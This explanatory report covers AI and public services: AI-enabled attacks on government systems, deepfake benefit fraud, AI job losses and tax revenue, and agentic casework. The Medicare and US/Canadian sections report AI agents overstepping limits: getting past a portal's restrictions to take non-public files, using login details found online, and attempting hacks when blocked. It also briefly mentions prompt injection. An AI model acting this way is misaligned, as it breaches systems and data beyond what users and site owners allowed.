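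Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, as Lynch and Corbett report in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Some of that increase may be because the NCSC had just published guidance on how to recognise such attacks.

On the night of 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an attempt to get into its systems. The department took a range of services offline as a precaution, as Pylas reported in *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (2026). The online service for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, came back after six days. The services for pensions and disability payments were still down on 2 December,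 according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026).

The department said that it was still making regular payments and had found no evidence that personal data had been stolen. However, some claimants reported late or missing payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), and the department moved 600 civil servants to its phone lines. It promised not to penalise people who missed an appointment or could not report a change in their circumstances because of the attack.

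In the earlier formula, Q stayed close to 1 for regular payments and fell to 0 for online access. Most of the visible disruption came from the department's own decision to disconnect. Trevor Dearing of the security firm Illumio approved of that decision in ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, but added that organisations disconnect everything when they cannot tell how far an intruder has moved through large, interconnected networks full of legacy systems. Illumio sells software for dividing up networks, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the reasoning is sound.

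Burnham inferred the use of AI from the speed and nature of the activity. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) points out that, at the start of December, the public still did not know how the attackers got in, who they were, or whether an agent ran the intrusion or only helped people run it. For now, the case is better evidence of how a benefits department copes without its website than of what AI adds to an attack.

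### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

An intrusion in Australia five months earlier came from an AI agent that OpenAI had asked to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a portal that published statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. It got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public files.

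Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach's aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
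| 11 September | Services Australia staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the national cyber agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records, personal information or passwords. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia rated the impact low, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct implications minor.

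The delay was more serious than the loss of data. The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the intrusion. Services Australia received no warning for the first 83, so even an instant repair after the email would have saved only five days. The agency has a round-the-clock security centre, but it learned of the intrusion from OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the intrusion might otherwise have gone undiscovered. He described it as "not super-sophisticated".

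Kwon apologised at the hearing. He said OpenAI had waited to establish the facts first, but had since learned to notify people even with partial information. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents took actions their users had not intended. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company now monitors models in real time during training and had reported a more recent incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. It was still reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026), so the count may rise.

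On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but has not released the review. It plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. The police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

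### Agents at US and Canadian government sites

The Medicare intrusion was the most successful of several similar episodes. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation Transluce, reports traces of agents at government sites in the records of two public web services. It describes two crude and unsuccessful hacking attempts, one on civil rights data at the US Department of Education and the other on Canada's national library and archives.

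Other agents used aggressive methods that fell short of hacking and sometimes broke a site's rules. The sites belonged to the White House, several federal departments and agencies, and agencies in five states. Cable and colleagues found no case in which an agent obtained non-public information.

OpenAI confirmed some of the activity. One agent used login details it found online to retrieve Census Bureau data that was already public, and others shared public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, on an online forum. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, OpenAI said none of this was a breach and was still investigating the attempt at the Department of Education. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that Transluce said it could not clearly attribute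 some of the wider activity to OpenAI. The records cover only agents whose traffic passed through two web services, so they cannot show how common such behaviour is.

The agents were mostly trying to answer ordinary research questions, and some tried other routes when a site blocked them. No user wanted to harm a government. This is a problem for the common practice of setting security priorities by asking who would want to attack a system and what they could gain. A portal of aggregate medicine statistics would rank low because it holds little that a criminal could sell, but an agent would look there for an answer about medicine spending. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company's models often use government sites as authoritative sources. Public bodies therefore also need to protect systems that hold useful information, even if it has little value to an attacker.

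Deterrence works poorly here too, because the threat of prosecution can influence only the company that runs an agent, not the agent itself, and the company may not know what the agent has done. An attacker can also exploit the persistence of a government's own agent by hiding instructions in a document it will read (prompt injection).

### Forged faces, voices and documents

An impostor may be able to pass identity checks without exploiting a software flaw. To prove their identity online, applicants typically photograph an official document and record a short video of their face. Software then checks that the document looks genuine, that the faces match and that a live person is in front of the camera. Telephone services may rely on a familiar voice and a few personal details. Generative AI can produce convincing fake documents, videos and voices. An impostor can use these to redirect an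 existing claimant's payments or to claim in the name of someone who has never applied.

The condition for filing an appeal, p × B > c, also applies to fraud. Suppose a forged application has a one-in-200 chance of passing the checks, and a successful one brings in £6,000 before the office notices. Each attempt brings in £30 on average, so a forger who spends £100 of labour per attempt loses money. If software cuts the cost to £1, 10,000 attempts cost £10,000 and bring in about £300,000, even though the checks are as accurate as before.

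Identity fraud was already expensive for governments before current AI tools were available. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated in 2023 that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total. Much of it involved stolen identities, and most of the payments date from 2020 and 2021. In England, a gang of five obtained £53.9 million between 2016 and 2021 through false universal credit claims supported by forged documents.

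AI's share of current losses is harder to establish. The UK's benefit fraud statistics classify cases by what the claimant misreported, such as earnings or savings, not by how the evidence was produced. An office that records suspected synthetic faces and voices separately would at least learn whether attempts to use them are increasing.

A stronger check relies less on appearance. Software can read the digitally signed chip in a passport or compare a claim with the issuing office's record, neither of which an image generator can alter. A short delay and a call to a known number before money goes to a new bank account would also catch some impostors who passed the first check.

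Stricter checks also shut out honest people. If a face check wrongly rejects 2% of a million genuine applicants, 20,000 people need another way to prove who they are. They may have no passport, an old phone or a face changed by illness. An appointment at a local office costs more than a video check, but without one the state protects its money by refusing benefits to eligible people. The same problem arises when governments use digital identity to limit agentic flooding. Sharing one identity service adds another risk, because an impostor who defeats it gains access to everything behind it.

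### What each preparation buys

**Removing an exposed system** eliminates its exposure, which suits an old service that mainly publishes figures. Services Australia will not reopen the Medicare portal, and the portal's public data is moving to the national open data site, according to *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare* (2026), an Albanian-language article that cites Reuters. If an office still needs a legacy system, NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* recommends replacing or isolating it where possible.

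**Faster repair** shortens R but causes small interruptions. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, written for governments and large organisations by Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, advises boards to accept brief outages from rapid repairs, including the occasional faulty repair. Twelve emergency repairs a year that each close a website for two hours add up to one lost service-day, whereas the attack on the DWP closed the universal credit website for six days. Managers who are judged on every outage have a reason to postpone repairs, so ministers may also need to change the managers' performance targets.

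**Separated networks** limit how far an intruder can move, and so how much an office has to switch off. This makes the fall in Q shallower, but it does not keep an intruder out of the first system. Separated networks are also hard to add to old systems that were built to share data freely.

**Tested backups** shorten recovery if staff practise restoring the service from the offline copies. An untested backup may prove incomplete when it is needed. Even a complete backup cannot recover stolen data from attackers.

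Assigning someone to receive warnings costs very little. It took almost 36 hours for anyone at Services Australia to see OpenAI's email, and another eight days passed before the prime minister's office knew. A monitored address and a rule about whom to tell would have saved time in September, though not in the months before.

**Duties on AI firms to notify** address those months, but their effect depends on when the reporting deadline starts to run. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 24 hours of recording the incident, Services Australia would have known about four weeks earlier. This would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet looked. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor agents, because otherwise a company could comply by not looking for incidents.

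Australia has not yet enacted either duty. Under the accepted recommendation, officials need only "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The recommendation sets no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). OpenAI told the October hearing that it would welcome such a requirement. The government expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties.

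ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the UK's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. The rules it describes are for the likely victims, such as essential services, data centres and IT providers, rather than for a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's system. A House of Commons committee lists the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten gaps in the UK's AI safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

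### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. The AI Security Institute says that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. Unlike an outsider, a public body can give a model its own source code, network plans and activity logs, and a software company can search a product before releasing it. If AI companies restrict their strongest models to trusted users, defenders also get a head start while those restrictions hold.

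An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw and doesn't care if an attempt breaks something, while a defender has to test each repair and keep the service running. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Louis Mosley of the data company Palantir, which has large contracts with British public bodies, argues that models find flaws faster than defenders can catch them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

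AI's effect on security probably differs between institutions, because AI has so far sped up finding flaws more than repairing them in old systems. Suppose a department's team can repair 20 flaws a month, and an AI tool raises the number it finds from 20 to 100. The backlog then grows by 80 a month. The team can still benefit by repairing the most dangerous flaws first, but a modern software company that can test and install repairs automatically benefits far more from the same tool. Defensive AI also needs access to the systems it protects, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that excessive access or poorly supervised automatic actions can give attackers new ways in.

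In October 2026, security researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a widely used programming language. Several Australian government websites went temporarily offline while staff made urgent repairs, even though the researchers were working to help defenders.

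## Job losses, benefit claims and tax revenue

Large job losses would make public bodies' work harder and also reduce the state's income, which a flood of appeals or a cyberattack leaves mostly intact. When someone loses a job, the state stops receiving tax on their wages and may start paying for benefits and perhaps retraining. If AI replaced many workers quickly, benefit offices would be at their busiest just as the finance ministry had less money to give them. No country has yet seen this happen, so it remains a contingency to plan for. There is some evidence about which workers AI might affect first, and more about how benefit offices cope with sudden mass unemployment.

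### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

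About half of that gap reflects growth in the less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. American unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings, so a graduate who has not found a first job usually receives nothing from it. Universal credit in the UK has no such requirement, so the same fall in hiring would increase claims there.

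Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, technology firms stopped hiring after a boom, and remote work may have made juniors less attractive to employers. However, leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, and interest rates and remote work explain little of it. The difference between the most and least exposed fifths is 19.3 percentage points before any adjustment, 17.4 after allowing for interest rates and 18.5 after allowing for remote work.

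Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation has a much larger effect. It shrinks the difference to 5.9 points with a standard error of 7.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Something unrelated to AI may be hurting graduates in general. Alternatively, AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at the written-down knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of a real effect. A similar divergence in jobs that need no degree gives the second explanation some support.

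The timing is also ambiguous, because some differences between exposed and other jobs predate ChatGPT. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, dates similar findings on hiring in the US and the UK from 2022, and ChatGPT was released only late that year. The gap is also smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary, reports that this discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Several earlier studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite also found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs. Other evidence suggests that AI plays a part. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of to help with them. AI is probably part of the explanation, but nobody can yet say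 how large a part.

In March 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK's official economic forecasts, expected unemployment to peak at about 5.3% that year, largely because people entering the labour force were struggling to find work. It judged weak demand to be the likely cause but could not rule out a lasting effect from AI or higher payroll taxes on employers.

### The American claims surge of 2020

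At the start of March 2020, Americans filed a little over 200,000 new unemployment claims a week. By early April, after the first pandemic closures, they were filing about six million. The states, which run unemployment insurance under federal rules, had far too little capacity to process so many claims. Under federal standards, a state should make 87% of first payments within two or three weeks. Most states missed that target in the summer of 2020, and some claimants waited months for payment.

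Old software caused part of the trouble. Many states processed claims on mainframes programmed in COBOL, a language from 1959, and New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew it. Congress considered topping up benefits to a share of each person's former wage, but many states could not have reprogrammed their systems in time, so it added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs. Newer systems also failed, including Florida's, which dated from 2013 and crashed so badly that the state handed out paper forms.

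Other failures came from the rules. Ordinary unemployment insurance excludes most self-employed people, so Congress created a temporary programme for them in March 2020. States had to set up a second application process during the surge, and many made self-employed people apply for the ordinary benefit first and wait for a refusal. At first, applicants to the temporary programme could declare themselves eligible without documents proving past earnings. This got money out sooner but made false claims easy, a problem that faster computers would not have solved.

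Staff shortages delayed the cases that software could not settle, such as disputes over whether a worker had resigned or been dismissed. Federal funding for this work largely follows the number of claims, and unemployment just before the crisis was at its lowest in about 50 years, so offices had few experienced staff when the crisis began. They then had to train recruits while the backlog grew. The three causes of delay also made one another worse. People phoned about claims held up by the software or an unclear rule, and answering those calls kept staff from deciding other claims.

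The other cost was fraud, which GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates at $100 billion to $135 billion. Federal auditors based the estimate on a sample of payments made between April 2020 and May 2023. The Department of Labor, which oversees the state programmes, objected that the figure was probably too high. The auditors defended their method but accept that nobody is likely ever to know the full amount. An earlier GAO report estimated more than $60 billion by extrapolating from the low end of the department's 2021 estimate of the fraud rate in the regular programme.

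States recovered little of the money by either estimate. By March 2023 they had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of the lower end of GAO's range. Paying before checking is therefore expensive, but checking every claim first would have made honest claimants wait even longer for money. Automated checks can also harm claimants, as they did before the pandemic when Michigan's system wrongly accused thousands of fraud. One compromise would be to pay a modest first instalment at once and the rest after the agency has confirmed the claimant's identity and earnings.

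Repairs to the unemployment insurance system have been slow. By September 2023, the Department of Labor had not fully implemented 16 of the 26 recommendations GAO had made since 2018. Congress had meanwhile withdrawn hundreds of millions of dollars in aid to the states, which GAO said would hurt fraud prevention, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023).

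A wave of AI job losses would probably build more slowly than the losses from the 2020 pandemic closures, which would give agencies time to recruit. It could also last longer, because many employers took their staff back when they reopened, whereas a firm that has automated a job may never fill it again.

### What happens to tax revenue

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits. If AI shifted 100 billion a year from wages taxed at 30% to profits taxed at 15%, the state would lose 30 billion in tax on wages and gain 15 billion in tax on profits. Its revenue would fall by 15 billion a year, before counting any extra tax from growth in output.

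Supporting people who lose their jobs could cost the state more than the lost tax revenue. If the lost jobs paid 40,000 each, 2.5 million people would be out of work. Benefits and retraining at 10,000 a year each would cost 25 billion. Adding the 15 billion in lost tax revenue brings the total gap to 40 billion. Helping people into new jobs would reduce both the support costs and the lost revenue.

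However, firms adopt AI because they expect to gain from it, so profits may rise by more than wages fall. The table uses the same invented tax rates. Its last column assumes that half of the additional profit goes to companies abroad, where the national government cannot tax it.

| Rise in profits when wages fall by 100 billion | Change in tax if all the profit is taxable at home | Change in tax if half is taxable at home |
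|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | −15 billion | −22.5 billion |
| 200 billion | 0 | −15 billion |
| 300 billion | +15 billion | −7.5 billion |
| 400 billion | +30 billion | 0 |

Growth can offset the loss, but how much growth that takes depends heavily on who receives the gains and where. If some of the gains go to other workers as higher pay, the state needs less growth to break even, because it taxes that pay at the higher rate.

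The UK's income tax and National Insurance, a payroll tax, raise about 18.5% of GDP out of total non-interest receipts of about 41%, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility's (OBR) *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). In an illustrative OBR scenario, wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 20% in 2075–76, while GDP is unchanged and the lost wages become profits. Because the average tax rate is 46% on wages and 27% on profits, revenue falls by 20 × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8% of GDP. The OBR calls this scenario "highly stylised", and a fall in wages this large is at the upper end of what economists have modelled. Labour's share of British income, defined more broadly, has been roughly stable since the mid-1980s, including while computers and the internet spread.

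Tax revenue in this scenario falls from 38% of GDP to about 34.2%. To collect the same amount of money, the government would need the economy to be about 11% larger than it would otherwise have been (38 ÷ 34.2 ≈ 1.11), which takes about 0.23 percentage points of extra growth a year over 45 years. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, within a range from under 0.1 to 0.8. Growth could plausibly make up the lost revenue, but only if the boost lasted for more than four decades. Even then, tax revenue would be a smaller share of GDP, while the OBR expects ageing and health costs to push non-interest spending from 40% of GDP to 49%.

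The strain would be greater if the change came within ten years. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate six scenarios for an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Total revenue over the decade ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower, and the net loss reaches 28% once they include support for displaced workers. They count gains that consumers receive as lower prices or free services, which are largely untaxed. They stress that the scenarios are not predictions and that results would differ greatly between countries.

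Federal revenue in the United States is particularly exposed to job losses because about three quarters of it comes from taxes on labour, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *The future of tax policy*. They also consider a more distant possibility, in which largely autonomous AI companies reinvest most of their earnings and report little taxable profit. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.

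Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, considers such worries overstated and argues that governments shouldn't redesign taxes around a decline in wages that may never come. She warns that moving taxes from labour to capital could slow the adoption of AI and reduce research, because many advanced firms pay for research out of retained earnings. Korinek and Lockwood share part of this concern and also oppose taxing robots or computing power for now. Unlike Long, they favour starting to change the tax system before the decline is clear.

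### Preparing for a surge that may not come

When a benefit expands automatically, the legislature doesn't have to write new rules during a crisis. The United States already has such a benefit for people who have used up their ordinary unemployment benefit, who can receive up to 13 more weeks when unemployment in their state is high enough. The standard trigger requires the share of insured workers who are claiming to be at least 5%, and at least 1.2 times its average over the same period in the previous two years.

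The second condition suits a sudden recession but could miss a gradual change. Suppose that AI raises the claiming rate by half a percentage point every year, from 3% to 3.5%, 4%, 4.5% and then 5%. The rate reaches the threshold in the final year, but the extra weeks don't start because it is only 5 ÷ 4.25 ≈ 1.18 times the average of the previous two years. If the rate keeps rising at the same pace, this ratio falls further and the standard trigger is never met. States may adopt an additional trigger at 6% that requires no comparison with earlier years, and this would eventually be met. Neither trigger counts young people who have never had a job, so a government worried about entry-level hiring would need one based on youth employment.

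Another advantage of a trigger is that nobody has to prove what caused the job losses. Someone laid off in an ordinary recession needs the money just as much, so a false alarm about AI does little harm. But benefits can run longer than necessary if the threshold is too low, and the government needs a reserve or the ability to borrow when the trigger takes effect.

Payment offices can test in advance whether they could pay benefits during a surge in claims. A test at five times the normal number of claims would reveal many weak points, but the 2020 surge was nearly 30 times normal, so engineers should keep raising the load until something fails. The test should cover identity checks, bank payments and phone lines as well as the website. Offices could also rehearse a rule change and record how many days they need to alter a benefit rate or admit a new group of claimants. These exercises cost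 little compared with replacing a system, but agencies would still need trained staff in a surge. They could keep a reserve of former caseworkers and civil servants from other departments who refresh their training each year.

Better payroll data would give offices more warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) and ADP now publish monthly figures by age and exposure to AI, but these cover only ADP's clients. The underlying study also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period and lacks job titles for about 30% of workers. Tax authorities already receive payroll returns from nearly every employer. Adding occupation to those returns would mean some extra paperwork for employers, but it would let officials see within weeks whether hiring was falling across the country, though not whether AI was responsible.

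Changing the tax mix takes longest. Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on taxes on consumption, including AI services people buy for their own use, and on unusually high profits, such as those from monopolies. This approach would allow a tax on a consumer's chatbot subscription but not on a factory's use of the same model, which would discourage investment. They also suggest public investment funds that own shares in AI companies. These funds would earn a lot if AI transformed the economy and little if it did not.

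Consumption taxes would have to rise sharply to fill a gap as large as the 3.8% of GDP in the OBR's scenario. The OBR expects value added tax, the UK's main tax on spending, to raise about 7.5% of GDP by 2075–76. Revenue from the tax would have to rise by about half, which implies a standard rate of about 30% instead of 20% if people's spending did not change. Displaced workers would pay that higher rate out of smaller incomes, so part of the new revenue would have to go back to them in higher benefits.

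## How AI agents carry out public-sector work

An office that faces more claims, longer appeals and a tighter budget may want to hand part of its casework to AI agents. *Where should governments start with agentic AI?* (Ommundsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical housing benefit application made at nine on a Sunday evening. By Monday morning, agents have verified the documents, assessed eligibility across three agencies and approved the claim without a government employee logging in. Some of these steps already exist in real systems, but mostly in separate ones and with a person still involved.

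### One claim from receipt to appeal

Suppose a tenant claims housing benefit because her employer has cut her hours. In this invented scheme, the state pays the part of her rent that exceeds 30% of her income. The agent runs at level 2, so an official must approve the award before the state pays it.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it may change | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The form and attached documents | Opens a case file and records the date of the claim | Staff enter paper and telephone claims |
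| Completeness check | The attachments and the list of required documents | Asks the tenant for anything missing | Staff help tenants who cannot get a document |
| Retrieval of records | Her entries in the identity, tenancy and tax registers | Copies them into the case file but alters no register | An official settles conflicts between records |
| Test against the rules | The case file and the benefit rules | Adds the calculated award to the file | An official decides anything the rules leave to judgement |
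| Draft decision | The completed file and model letters | Writes a draft with reasons | Nothing yet |
| Approval | Nothing new | Nothing | An official checks the file and approves, amends or rejects the draft |
| Notice | The approved decision | Sends the letter and schedules the payment | Staff answer the tenant's questions |
| Appeal | The appeal and the original file | Assembles the papers for the hearing | A different official decides, and then a tribunal if necessary |

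An error at the retrieval step can carry through all the later steps. Say the tenant's rent is 800 a month and her new payslip shows an income of 1,200, but the tax register still has her old income of 1,800. The award is 800 − 0.3 × 1,200 = 440 based on the payslip, but 800 − 0.3 × 1,800 = 260 based on the register. An agent set up to trust the register would underpay her by 180 a month, even though its arithmetic was correct, and write a coherent letter explaining the award. The file therefore has to show the official both incomes.

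If the agent left the payslip out of the first file, it may also leave it out of the appeal papers, so the official who hears the appeal needs access to the original documents.

Germany's federal digital ministry has built a tool that does much of the work of preparing decisions on construction permits. According to the World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), the tool can screen an application on the day it arrives, match the facts to the relevant law and draft a decision under human oversight. For a wind turbine, it searches only the environmental and regional rules that apply, because searching all administrative law would take too much computing power and money. The ministry has given it limited autonomy for now.

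### How agents differ from older systems

Governments automated benefit decisions long before agents existed, and people now call nearly all of these systems AI. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes. It puts two systems in different classes only if a technical difference between them affects a public value, for example by making it harder for a citizen to contest a decision.

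In a hand-coded system, such as Florida's ACCESS system for benefit eligibility, programmers write the rules. When such a system fails, the cause is typically a wrongly coded rule, and an auditor can find the faulty line. Even a correctly coded rule can be unfair. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months may disadvantage women on maternity leave.

A glass-box system learns its rules from data, but experts can inspect them. For example, a county in Pennsylvania uses logistic regression, a statistical formula whose weights an auditor can read, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. In a black-box system, such as a deep neural network for recognising faces, the learned rules are too complex to inspect, so auditors have to test how the system behaves.

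General-purpose systems are black-box systems trained for broad use, often by an outside company. A public body can adopt one without hiring AI engineers but has little control over how it was made. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take part of their workers' tips, because the city had not tested the model enough on local law. The fifth class, agentic systems, adds tools to a general-purpose model. An agent that made the same error could go on to approve a firm's unlawful payroll.

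Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that someone able to intervene needs to monitor agents while they run, because an agent may act before an official sees its work.

An office can combine several classes in one workflow. In the tenant's case, the agent could gather the figures and pass them to a hand-coded calculator, which always gives the same award for the same income and rent. The reasons in her letter should come from the calculator's record, because a language model's explanation of a decision may not reflect how the decision was reached.

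The typology also helps readers judge evidence. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that most did not describe the system they studied clearly enough for readers to classify it.

### What governments have deployed

How an agent is deployed affects who is likely to notice its mistakes. When an agent helps staff, an official usually sees its work first. When it serves citizens, the applicant may be the only person who sees a wrong answer, and may not recognise it as wrong. When agents act across agencies, each office sees only its own part of the case.

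An agent that serves citizens doesn't have to belong to the government. Parazzoli and Monge (2026) point out in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* that people already paste links to government pages into ChatGPT and ask it to figure out a procedure or even carry it out.

Most of the available figures come from the governments that run the systems, in case studies collected by the World Economic Forum. A World Bank specialist described further examples in November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* describes the British plan. The account of the most ambitious plan, that of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), comes from *Beware of Government by AI*, by two critics, Ramos and Stojmenova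 Duh.

| System | Task | Stage | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps staff** | | | | |
| German Federal Employment Agency | Turns requests for software changes into work tickets | Pilot | Could save about 150 staff hours a month | World Economic Forum |
| UAE federal personnel agent | Answers employees' questions and handles routine requests | Live, for more than 50,000 employees | Resolves over 80% of questions on personnel law and policy without staff | World Economic Forum |
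| **Serves citizens** | | | | |
| Ukraine's Diia.AI | Issues income certificates through a chat | Live since September 2025 | 290,000 users and 7,000 certificates | World Economic Forum |
| Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov | Renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire | Live | None given | Biometric Update |
| Singapore's computer-use agent | Guides people through a mock application for social assistance | Test in a closed environment | None given | Biometric Update |
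| British assistant for job seekers | Gives career advice and helps people find work | Announced in January 2026, with a pilot expected that year | None given | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| **Acts across agencies** | | | | |
| Estonia's Bürokratt | Queries state data to answer citizens; may later coordinate agencies' own agents | Upgrade of an older chatbot under way | None given | Rystrøm and colleagues |
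| UAE plan for agentic services | Runs half of government services | Announced in April 2026, with a two-year deadline | None given | Ramos and Stojmenova Duh |

None of these results measures accuracy. The UAE's 80% is the share of questions the agent handled alone, which could include wrong answers that employees accepted. The German estimate assumes 20 tickets a day at 20 minutes each, or about 147 hours over 22 working days. That is all the time staff used to spend on the task, so the estimate leaves no time for checking the agent's tickets.

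Diia.AI is the best example of an agent that completes a public service, but it has issued only one income certificate for about every 41 users, so most people must have come for something else or left without one. Income certificates are an easy case because the state already holds the data and no one has to make a judgement. Ukraine also limits the risk by giving the model no direct access to personal data.

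Abu Dhabi's licence renewals may be simple enough to run without an AI agent. A hand-coded program could also find licences that expire next month, fill in the form and collect the fee. Whether AutoGov needs an agent depends on how it handles exceptions, such as a firm whose ownership has changed.

The most used services are chatbots that give information but take no action. Kannan's *What happens when AI moves from assisting to acting autonomously* reports that Kisan e-Mitra, which answers Indian farmers' questions about government schemes in 11 regional languages, had handled more than 9.5 million queries by March 2026. Britain has added a similar tool for all government guidance to its official app, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. Capgemini's *GovTech* acknowledges that governments have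 not yet applied agentic AI at scale. Capgemini is a consultancy that promotes the technology to governments, so it has little reason to understate its use.

### Which steps are ready

The World Economic Forum worked with Capgemini on a framework that ranks 70 recurring government functions by their readiness for agents. Experts rated each function from 1 to 4 on nine criteria. Three of these give its potential P: whether software can do the work, whether the work needs an agent rather than something simpler, and how large or important it is. Three more give the practical difficulty D, from poor data, awkward integration and staff resistance. The last three give the risk K, from unfairness, serious errors and sensitive data. Readiness R is then:

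R = P − (D + K) / 2

Functions scoring above 1.5 count as highly ready, and those scoring from 1.0 to 1.5 as moderately ready. The table applies the framework's scores to parts of the tenant's claim.

| Part of the claim | P | D | K | R | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating documents | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 | High |
| Calculating the benefit | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.50 | Medium |
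| Processing the payment | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 | Medium |
| Taking in the application | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Medium |
| Handling a complaint | 3.00 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0.83 | Low |

The framework ranks assessing eligibility 61st of 70 functions and coordinating services between agencies 64th, which puts them among the last things a government should attempt. But Ommundsen, who works for the World Economic Forum, introduces the framework with the example of a claim for which three agencies assess eligibility overnight without staff.

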